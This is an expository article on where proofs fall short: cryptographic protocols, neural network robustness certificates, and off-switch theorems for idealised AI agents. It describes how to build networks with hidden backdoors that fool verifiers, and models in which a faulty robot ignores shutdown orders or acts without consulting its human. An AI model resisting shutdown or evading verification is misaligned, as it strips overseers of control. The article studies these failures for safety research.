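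The proof for OCB3 also depends on a condition that had been neglected. Liénardy and Lafitte, in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces allowing for a break* (2023), point out that one of its lemmas excludes a certain all-zero input to the cipher. A nonce shorter than six bits produces exactly that input. With an empty nonce, a single forgery attempt succeeds with probability 1/8, whereas the theorem allows at most about 2^−121. One encryption under an empty nonce also has a 1/4 chance of revealing a secret value that lets an attacker break both confidentiality and authenticity until the key changes.

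OCB3's designers had suggested in a footnote that nonces be 1 to 15 bytes long or have a fixed length. The internet specification sets only an upper limit, and the widely used library Bouncy Castle follows it. Software normally measures nonce lengths in whole bytes, so only an empty nonce is dangerous in practice, and few programs would use one. Requiring nonces to be at least six bits long solves the problem.

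For both OCB2 and OCB3, the proof failed to support the full published theorem. An attacker could break OCB2 in ordinary use, but can break OCB3 only if someone uses it in an unusual way.

### SSH: a length field that the receiver had to trust

SSH sends data in packets. Each packet begins with its length, a 32-bit number, followed by the data and some padding. The sender encrypts all of this together. A message authentication code (MAC), which works like the tag in OCB2, lets the receiver detect changes.

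Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found that SSH's original design failed the standard definition of secure encryption. Each packet's encryption started from the last ciphertext block of the previous packet, and an attacker who saw that block in advance could tell which of two chosen messages the sender had encrypted. They proposed several small changes and proved that the changed versions withstand chosen-ciphertext attacks. One version started each packet from a fresh random block and used random padding. Another used counter mode, in which the cipher encrypts a running counter and the sender combines the output with the message. In a draft internet standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) wrote that software with the draft's changes "will provably resist" several classes of attack, including those that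 rely on the receiver's reactions.

In their model, the attacker submits a complete ciphertext and learns whether the receiver rejects it. In real software, only the encrypted length field shows where a packet ends, so the receiver has to decrypt the first block, read the length and act on it before it can check the MAC.

Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), exploited this early step. Their target was cipher block chaining (CBC), the usual way of encrypting SSH packets at the time, in which

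c_i = E(c_(i−1) ⊕ p_i), and so p_i = c_(i−1) ⊕ D(c_i).

Here p_i is a block of the message, c_i is the matching ciphertext block and D is decryption. The attacker captures a block c_i and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it to p′ = c ⊕ D(c_i), where c is the last ciphertext block the server received before it. The attacker has seen both c and c_(i−1), so anything they learn about p′ also tells them about p_i, the original text:

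p_i = p′ ⊕ c ⊕ c_(i−1).

The server treats the first 32 bits of p′ as a length and waits for that much data. The attacker sends random blocks until the server reports a MAC error, and the amount of data sent reveals the length. If the server makes no other checks, this always works and takes about 2^27 blocks, or two gigabytes, on average.

OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH installations, did check the length first. It rejected any length above 2^18 bytes, then any that didn't give a whole number of blocks. A random 32-bit number passes the first check with probability 2^18/2^32 = 2^−14 and, with 16-byte blocks, then passes the second with probability 1/16. The checks made the attack less likely to succeed, but they produced different errors, which gave the attacker information.

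| Target | Bits of text recovered | Chance per attempt | What the attacker observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH without length checks | 32 | 1 | how much data the server accepts before a MAC error |
| OpenSSH | 14 | 2^−14 (1 in 16,384) | which of the two length checks fails |
| OpenSSH | 18 | 2^−18 (1 in 262,144) | that the packet passes both checks |
| OpenSSH | 32 | 2^−18 | how much data, at most 2^14 blocks, the server accepts before a MAC error |

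Each attempt ends the connection, but under the SSH specification, software should reconnect after an error, which lets the attacker try again. If a program sends the same password at the start of each connection, 16,384 connections give the attacker about a 63% chance of learning 14 bits of it. The attack is weak against any single user, but much stronger than the 2002 attack because it recovers actual text and doesn't require the attacker to choose any messages.

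The attack also works against the version with a fresh random block and random padding, which Bellare and colleagues had proved secure. Their theorem is still true, but Albrecht and colleagues explain that its model treated all decryption failures alike and ignored that encrypted data determines how much input the receiver needs. The attacker model failed because real attackers can deliver a packet piece by piece and watch what happens after each piece.

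OpenSSH's developers initially had trouble judging the danger. In their advisory, they complained that CPNI, the British agency that issued the first report, had included no detailed technical description and was unwilling to share more.

Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, gave the attacker these abilities in their model and let decryption depend on the decrypted text, as it does in real SSH software. They proved the counter-mode version secure under those conditions. Counter mode resists the 2009 attack because moving a ciphertext block to a new position combines it with a different part of the cipher's output, so the result is unrelated to the original text. Paterson and Watson wrote that the attacks "partially invalidate" the 2002 analysis. That analysis had nevertheless recommended counter mode, which remained secure in the more realistic model.

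### WPA2: a secret key that devices used twice

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. In this four-way handshake, each side confirms that the other knows the network's shared secret, and both derive a fresh session key for encrypting data. In 2005 researchers proved that the session key stays secret. Vanhoef (2017), in slides on his attack, noted that researchers had also proved the encryption protocol secure, and that in over a decade nobody had found any attack on the handshake except password guessing.

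The encryption protocol needs a different nonce for every packet under the same key. Devices use a counter as the nonce and reset it when they install a session key, which is safe if the key is new.

In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens found a way to make a device install the same key again. The device installs the key after the third message of the handshake and answers with the fourth. Wi-Fi often loses messages, so an access point that doesn't receive the fourth message sends the third one again. The device accepts the repeat, reinstalls the key and resets its counter. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

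The device then encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used. WPA2's usual encryption protocol, CCMP, turns the key and nonce into a string of bits and combines it with the packet. If two packets M₁ and M₂ get the same string S, then

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ S) = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

The string disappears, and an attacker who knows or can guess one packet can compute the other. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a white paper on the attack, attackers can use this to take over connections and insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages. With some of the alternative encryption protocols, they can also forge packets.

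The attack doesn't contradict the 2005 theorem, because the attacker never learns the session key. It doesn't contradict the proof for the encryption protocol either, because that proof requires nonces not to repeat. No one had stated the property needed to combine the two proofs, which is that a device installs each session key only once, or at least never resets the packet counter while it keeps the same key. The failure was in the handshake's security definition, which required the key to be secret but set no condition on when or how often a device could start using it.

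In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that got around their earlier countermeasures, so they proposed better ones. Other researchers then built a formal model of WPA2 in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of protocols. The model covered the four-way handshake, group key renewal, a sleep mode and data encryption. It also let the attacker exploit repeated nonces, which did no harm in earlier models because those assumed perfect encryption. The model reproduced the key reinstallation attacks when the countermeasures were left out, and once they were added, the researchers could prove that the session keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides.

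### Dilithium: a wrong proof for a sound scheme

A mistake in a proof doesn't always mean the scheme is weak. Dilithium (now ML-DSA) uses Fiat–Shamir with aborts, Vadim Lyubashevsky's version of the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the signer discards some attempts at a signature. BLISS and "many more" schemes also use it (Hülsing 2024, *Fiat-Shamir with Aborts*).

To prove such a scheme secure, cryptographers first use the random oracle model to show that seeing signatures doesn't help a forger. They can then concentrate on a forger who sees only the public key.

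Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium*, found a gap in this first step. It appeared in several published proofs, including Dilithium's, for attackers with and without quantum access to the hash function. The proofs did not properly account for the discarded attempts. These attempts also use hash values, and the values that lead to a discard are not quite random, because the signer rejects some more often than others.

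The researchers found the gap while trying to write one of the proofs in a form a computer could check. The proof's original authors confirmed the gap, which seemed to have no simple fix. NIST had chosen Dilithium for standardisation the year before.

Barbosa and colleagues wrote new proofs for quantum and non-quantum attackers, and checked the non-quantum proof with EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. They calculated that Dilithium kept its claimed level of security, and reported on NIST's forum that its parameters did not need to change. Another group had independently found and repaired the same flaw. Because the method is so common, Barbosa and colleagues urged everyone who had used it to recheck their proofs.

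Only the proof failed here, and nobody derived an attack from the gap. But nobody could have known that the proof was the only problem until someone repaired it. Inoue and Minematsu also began by trying to repair a small gap in the proof of a scheme they trusted.

### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers were arguing about the value of such proofs before any of these four problems was known. In 2004 Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes published an essay criticising what the field called provable security. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, replied in 2006. In 2007 Koblitz took the criticism to a wider audience of mathematicians, and Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz, Hugo Krawczyk and Avi Wigderson wrote letters in reply, some of them angry.

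Koblitz and Menezes objected to the confidence that the word "proof" inspires, not to reductions themselves. Cryptographic proofs are long and technical, and few people check them closely. The 1994 proof for OAEP, a popular way of encrypting with RSA, stood for seven years before Victor Shoup found a gap in it. Others then proved the RSA version secure by a different argument. Koblitz and Menezes also complained that many reductions are so loose that they guarantee almost nothing at the key sizes people use. HAWK's reduction later had an extreme form of this problem.

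Their most worrying example was HMQV, a key exchange that Krawczyk presented in 2005 as an improvement on the older MQV. MQV had no comparable proof, and its users had to check that each public key they received was valid. Krawczyk argued that his proof made this check unnecessary, and skipping it saved time. A designer without a proof would probably have kept the check. Menezes, a co-inventor of MQV, found mistakes in the proof and showed that without the check an attacker could recover a user's private key.

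Goldreich's best argument was that cryptographers have no good substitute for definitions and proofs. An engineer can test a bridge under the loads it will carry, but nobody can test a cipher against every strategy a future attacker might invent. Without an exact definition, people can't agree on what counts as a break. A reduction replaces an unlimited variety of attacks on the scheme with one stated problem that mathematicians can study. If people read more into a theorem than it states, they should read it more carefully, and they should replace a wrong proof with a correct one. Goldreich did not defend every result that people called a proof, and he had warned against relying on random oracles.

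The later cases partly support both sides. OCB2 supports Koblitz and Menezes's claim that few people check proofs, since its error lasted twice as long as OAEP's and a second published proof missed it. Someone choosing an encryption mode in 2010 would have been wrong to treat OCB2's proof as strong evidence that it was secure. But Inoue and Minematsu found the attack by reading the proof, where they found the exact condition that OCB2 violated. Trying to prove SSH secure exposed a weakness in the original design and led to a better one. Goldreich was therefore right that researchers should keep writing proofs, and Koblitz and Menezes were right that users should not put much trust in a proof that few people have checked.

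Proof assistants have since weakened one of the critics' objections. A computer-checked proof of OCB2 would have required someone to show that the mode met the lemma's condition, and the attempt would have failed. Checking the SSH and WPA2 proofs by computer would have made no difference, because the theorems were true. Albrecht and colleagues found the behaviour missing from the SSH proof by reading OpenSSH's source code, which showed the order in which the program decrypted the length, checked it and reported errors.

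## Robustness certificates for neural networks: proofs over real numbers, programs in floating point

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. They developed ways to train networks to resist them and tested these defences against the attacks they knew, but this showed only that those attacks failed. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) recount in *Breaking certified defenses* that many of the defences proved easy to break, which led researchers to look for proofs.

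A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Unlike most cryptographic proofs, it doesn't assume that some problem is hard to solve, because it shows that no adversarial example exists within that distance. But each certificate covers only the inputs around that one, and it guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

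### Exact verification

Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once you fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. An exact verifier searches all the on/off patterns for an input within the stated distance that gets a different label, and either finds one or proves that there is none.

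There are too many patterns to check one by one. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft, long a standard test case, has 300 units and so up to 2^300 patterns. Verifiers shorten the search by first working out which units can never switch. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) introduced MIPVerify, an exact verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than the earlier Reluplex.

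Other verifiers save time by tracking only the range of values each unit can take. Suppose units a and b both equal an input x between 0.4 and 0.6, and the label stays the same as long as a − b + 0.1 is positive. The label never changes, because a − b is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for a − b = −0.2, so it can't issue a certificate. If it splits the range of x into four equal parts and checks each separately, the lowest value it has to allow for is −0.05, so it can issue the certificate. The best current verifiers combine this kind of splitting with tighter bounds.

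### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't look inside the network, so it works for larger ones. The program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Moving the input slightly barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight limit on the change. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every input within the distance

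R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers in the input.

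If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The formula comes from the worst case, in which moving the input by a distance d lowers the winner's probability to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the inverse of Φ⁻¹. At d = 0.3 the winner still has at least 75% of the vote. At d = 0.64 it may have only 50%, which is a tie.

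The program has to estimate pA and pB from a sample of votes, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, such as 0.1%. Sampling also limits the certified distance R. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives an R of about 3.8σ.

### Rounding errors inside the certified distance

These proofs are about real numbers, but computers use floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every step. In the usual 64-bit format, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2020 is too small to change 10^20. If it cancels the two 10^20 terms first, it gets 2020. The verifier and the network may round differently.

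In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify's certificates for two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just certified it, then searched the edge of the certified region for a version that the running network mislabelled. They tested 32 images for each classifier, running the networks with five standard software routines that do the same calculation in different ways. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these successes, and the most resistant routine for 8.

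Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, did the same with unaltered test images. They also attacked linear classifiers, for which a short formula gives the exact certified distance. Computing the distance between the original and altered inputs also involves rounding, so they counted successes twice, once with the distance as ordinary software computes it and once with an upper bound on the true distance.

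| Certified classifier | Success rate, computed distance | Success rate, true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | around 50% | around 5% |
| Linear classifiers for handwritten digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Small neural network, exact verifier | 15.83% | not tested |
| Very small neural network, bound-based verifier | 2.6% | not tested |

If the certificates were correct, every figure in the table would be zero. But the middle column overstates the danger, because some of the altered inputs may actually lie just outside the certified distance. For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues also chose the distance to suit the attack. They first found a mislabelled image, then ran the verifier on the original at exactly the distance between the two. The 15.83% therefore does not measure the share of ordinary certificates that an attacker could break.

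Subtracting a small safety margin from each certified distance would stop many of these attacks, but it wouldn't restore the proof, because rounding errors grow with the number of inputs and operations and can exceed the margin. Jin and colleagues produced errors of up to about 1,000 in the certified distance for an artificial linear classifier with very large inputs.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

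Rounding does far more damage if the attacker also designs the network. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that relies on a unit that adds 1, a huge number and the negative of that number. The sum is 1 in the running network but 0 in MIPVerify's calculation, because the two add the terms in different orders. The unit therefore works as a switch that can be on in the running network but is always off in MIPVerify's calculation.

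Zombori and colleagues used the switch to add a backdoor to a classifier for handwritten digits. When the top left pixel is slightly brighter than black, the network shifts its answer by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. Brightening that pixel is well within the distance they set the verifier to check, so the verifier should have found an adversarial example for every test image. It found one for 4.38% of them, the same share as for the original network. A weight of 2^54 would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, but the designer can replace it with weights of about 6.5 spread over 20 layers.

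This attacker is realistic wherever a supplier submits a network to an authority for approval. As in the 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir, the attacker gains an advantage by choosing the program that the proof is about. All of these rounding attacks exploit a failure of fit, because the proof is about a network that computes with real numbers, while the network that people run uses floating point.

### What it costs to account for rounding

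Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against their own attack: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The digit classifier's test accuracy stayed at 98.11%. After the change, the huge numbers no longer cancel, so the switch either stays off permanently or shows up in the verifier's calculation, each with a probability of about one half. In a test where the backdoor still worked after the change, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. An authority could cover both outcomes by approving the altered network instead of the original. But the defence is specific to this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expected other attacks.

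Sound rounding is more general. The verifier replaces each number with an interval that must contain the true value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. With two decimal places, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.33 to 0.34. Jin and colleagues proved that certificates computed this way are valid, and their attack's success rate against random linear classifiers fell to zero. Each operation takes more computation. The intervals also widen as the calculation goes on, so the verifier certifies somewhat shorter distances.

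The intervals also have to cover the rounding in the network that people run. Jia and Rinard point out that a certificate that is sound for one routine can become invalid if an engineer switches to a faster routine or a lower-precision chip. Exact arithmetic would avoid this, but they knew of no deep-learning library that supported it, and doubted that exact verification would be fast enough.

They also suggest restricting the network to coarse values. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is always below 0.005, the program can remove the error by rounding to the nearest multiple. This may make the network less accurate. The 2026 verification competition includes three traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are all or mostly 1 and −1. The two with a few ordinary weights label 96.5% and 95.3% of German signs correctly. The one with none labels 81.5% correctly,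 though it also works with smaller images.

Some verifiers based on bounds avoid the numerical mistakes that MIPVerify's solver makes, but by 2025 researchers had constructed networks that provably mislead every sound verifier they knew of. The researchers exploited the difference between the full-precision network and the version that a machine actually runs, so such a network can behave as certified on some systems and swap its answers on another. The verifiers proved a true statement about something other than the deployed system, just as engineers had proved masking secure for an algorithm and then built chips that computed extra values.

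### Verifiers in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property or found a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

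Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or lacking a counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. The true number of false proofs could be higher, because for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two of the benchmarks address this, one by using logic puzzles with known answers and the other by including counterexamples that are hard to find.

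The organisers also changed how they handled rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the specification by at most 10^−4, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, and tools that had proved the property lost none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes results reproducible but does not settle borderline cases for every implementation.

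One entrant, PyRAT, offers sound rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. It came third, settling 2,679 problems. But it competed on a machine with a graphics processor, for which its developers don't promise sound rounding, so the result doesn't show how much sound rounding reduces performance.

Even without sound rounding, proofs can take a lot of computing time, and networks trained to make them easier are less accurate. One benchmark uses six image classifiers that researchers trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best of them for changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 labels 57.2% of test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers label well over 90% correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly with a certificate, is 35.5%. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000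 test problems from the six networks and ran out of time on 2,994.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify, so one benchmark uses transformers reduced to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

### Images that look the same but lie far apart

The attack by Ghiasi and colleagues would have worked even with perfect arithmetic. They made large, smooth changes to an image, mostly by lightening and darkening whole areas without altering the colours. The result still looked natural but lay far outside the certified distance of the original. They chose the changes so that the network gave a wrong label to the new image and to everything near it, so the program certified that label.

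The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had longer certified distances on average than natural ones at all four noise levels (0.65 compared with 0.47 at σ = 0.5, for example). On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the averages were about equal at the lowest noise level and clearly shorter for altered images at the other two. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks with certificates based on bounds. For changes of up to 8 levels, the smaller networks certified a wrong label for 33% of the altered images on average, and the right label for only 28% of natural ones.

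All these certificates were true, in that the network did give the same answer everywhere within the stated distance of the altered image. The mistake was to treat the certificate as a sign that nobody had tampered with the image or that the label was right. In cryptographic terms, the security definition failed, because the certified property was not the one people wanted. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that certificates can't be used to distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, since both can have them. Certificates can also help an attacker, by showing how far an input has to move before its label can change. An attack that used them found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks.

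A bound on distance is a poor substitute for human judgement. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by about 3 levels out of 255. In a typical ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 numbers, the same distance changes each by less than half a level. Few people would mind if that photograph were brightened by 10 levels, but this moves the image a distance of about 15.

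Better arithmetic can't close this gap, so researchers have tried to certify more meaningful changes. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers all the views from a moving camera, but only for movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and its certificates cover only the versions that network can produce.

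A third benchmark deals with language, including questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. To represent all sentences with the same meaning, the designers generated variants of a sentence with typos, changed words and new phrasing, then took the smallest box containing the resulting 30-dimensional points. A verifier can prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a phrasing the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

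## Theorems about idealised AI agents and what they assume

A robustness certificate covers one answer from a neural network. An AI agent chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again, so a guarantee about an agent has to cover its choices, such as whether it will let people switch it off. Researchers have proved several such theorems about idealised agents. Some of these agents play a game with only a couple of moves, and others need unlimited computing power. In these theorems, the agent itself takes the attacker's place, because it looks for the course of action that scores best on its objective, including any its designers overlooked.

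### A robot that is unsure what people want

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proves that a robot can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is trying to serve a human and is unsure what that human wants.

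In their game, the robot is considering an action that has value U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +4 or −2 with equal chance. Acting at once yields

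½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1

on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which yields

½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

The robot does better by waiting because the human's decision depends on information that the robot lacks. Free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average, and the theorem is an application of that principle. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad. Its advantage over the next best option is

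min( Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ),

which in the example is the smaller of 2 and 1.

The result depends heavily on the human being rational. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting yields

½ × (1 − ε) × 4 + ½ × ε × (−2) = 2 − 3ε,

which beats acting only if ε is below 1/3. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it gives the good outcome a 90% chance, acting yields 3.4 and waiting yields 3.6 − 3.8ε, so the human has to be wrong less than about 5% of the time. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than doing what it already considers best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard this as always a fault. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch.

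People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/τ)), where a larger τ means more random behaviour. For τ = 2, this human blocks the +4 action 12% of the time and allows the −2 action 27% of the time. Waiting then yields about 1.49, still more than acting. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

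σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices track U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants has more reason to wait, but in the paper's simulations it also delivers less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Waiting also loses its advantage if consulting the human reduces the payoff too much. In the first example, if having the human consider the proposal reduces the payoff by c, waiting yields 2 − c and is no longer the better choice once c exceeds 1.

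Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Later papers change the game but still link uncertainty to deference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers a robot that cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, with such a human, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. It warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that do not account for their own uncertainty, but notes that its assumption of a shared prior is unlikely to hold in practice.

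### A sign error in the reward

The robot in the theorem is uncertain about U, but its uncertainty is accurate. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if programmers make a mistake in the formula that relates the human's preferences to the reward. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is just as unsure about θ as the others, but it values the risky option at 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe option's 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the human tells it about θ.

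In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. A loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% can add at most 1.9, and the human loses on average whatever instructions they give. Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky path. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better than stopping for either value of θ, so it ignores the order to stop.

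Wiring the button to override the robot's decision does help. The human can order the safe option and press the button if the robot takes the risky one. This yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if another path avoids the point where the button works, the faulty robot takes it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes working robots shut down as well. Carey also tries compensating the robot with exactly the reward it would have expected for continuing. The robot then has no reason to resist shutdown, but even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its hardware for something else, changes its choice.

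Carey concludes that, unless designers can rule out such errors, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". People need the button most when the rest of the system has gone wrong, so it shouldn't require the prior, the reward formula and the list of actions to all be right. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, with code that engineers could verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the same framework.

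The original theorem is still true, because it assumes that the robot has the right reward formula and prior. The faulty robot doesn't meet that assumption, much as BIKE's decryption failures were too frequent to meet the assumptions of the theorem its designers relied on. An uncertain robot is safer only if its uncertainty covers the mistake its designers make, and they don't know in advance which mistake that will be.

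### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

A capable AI system would often know more than its user, but in the original game the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, while keeping the human rational and giving both players the same payoff.

One of their examples is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The robot has code that works on only one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0.

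| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, a human with version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The players do better if the robot runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. The human then knows that the robot has the newer code whenever it asks, and again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best they can achieve, but the human never gets the chance to press the switch when the robot has the older code.

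The original theorem still holds as a special case. If the human knows everything the robot knows, the robot can always wait without losing anything, even if neither of them knows the whole situation. The robot never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows. Garber and colleagues also show that telling the human more can make the robot wait less, contrary to what one might expect.

In a second version of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B.

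| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, giving the human better information makes the robot ask less often. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the robot always to ask. The human then agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 6/6 = 1. If the human can see the whole number, always asking would yield 7/6. The players can reach 8/6 if the robot runs type A immediately and asks only about type B, because the human then knows exactly which code each request concerns.

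Communication can have the same effect. If the robot can send the human everything it has observed, always waiting is again among the best plans. But if the robot has a limited set of messages, adding one message to the set can turn a robot that always waits into one that almost never does. The odd effects of better information also occur when the human draws no conclusions from the robot's requests, so they don't depend on elaborate coordination.

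Garber and colleagues raise the objection that it may not matter if a robot sometimes acts without asking, because a robot that maximises the human's payoff is doing what the human wants. They answer that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. They don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice, and they keep the assumptions of a single round, free feedback, shared payoffs and a rational human. The objection also shows that the original guarantee is narrow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot waits when waiting gives the best expected result, but people who want an off switch usually want it to work even when the robot calculates that they are making a mistake.

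### AIXI and its choice of prior

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent meant to act as well as possible in any environment that a computer could simulate. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every computable environment at once and gives each a starting weight that depends on its simplicity:

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

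where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment ν. An environment with a 20-bit description starts with 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit description. Environments that predict the observations badly lose weight as evidence accumulates. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments by their current weights.

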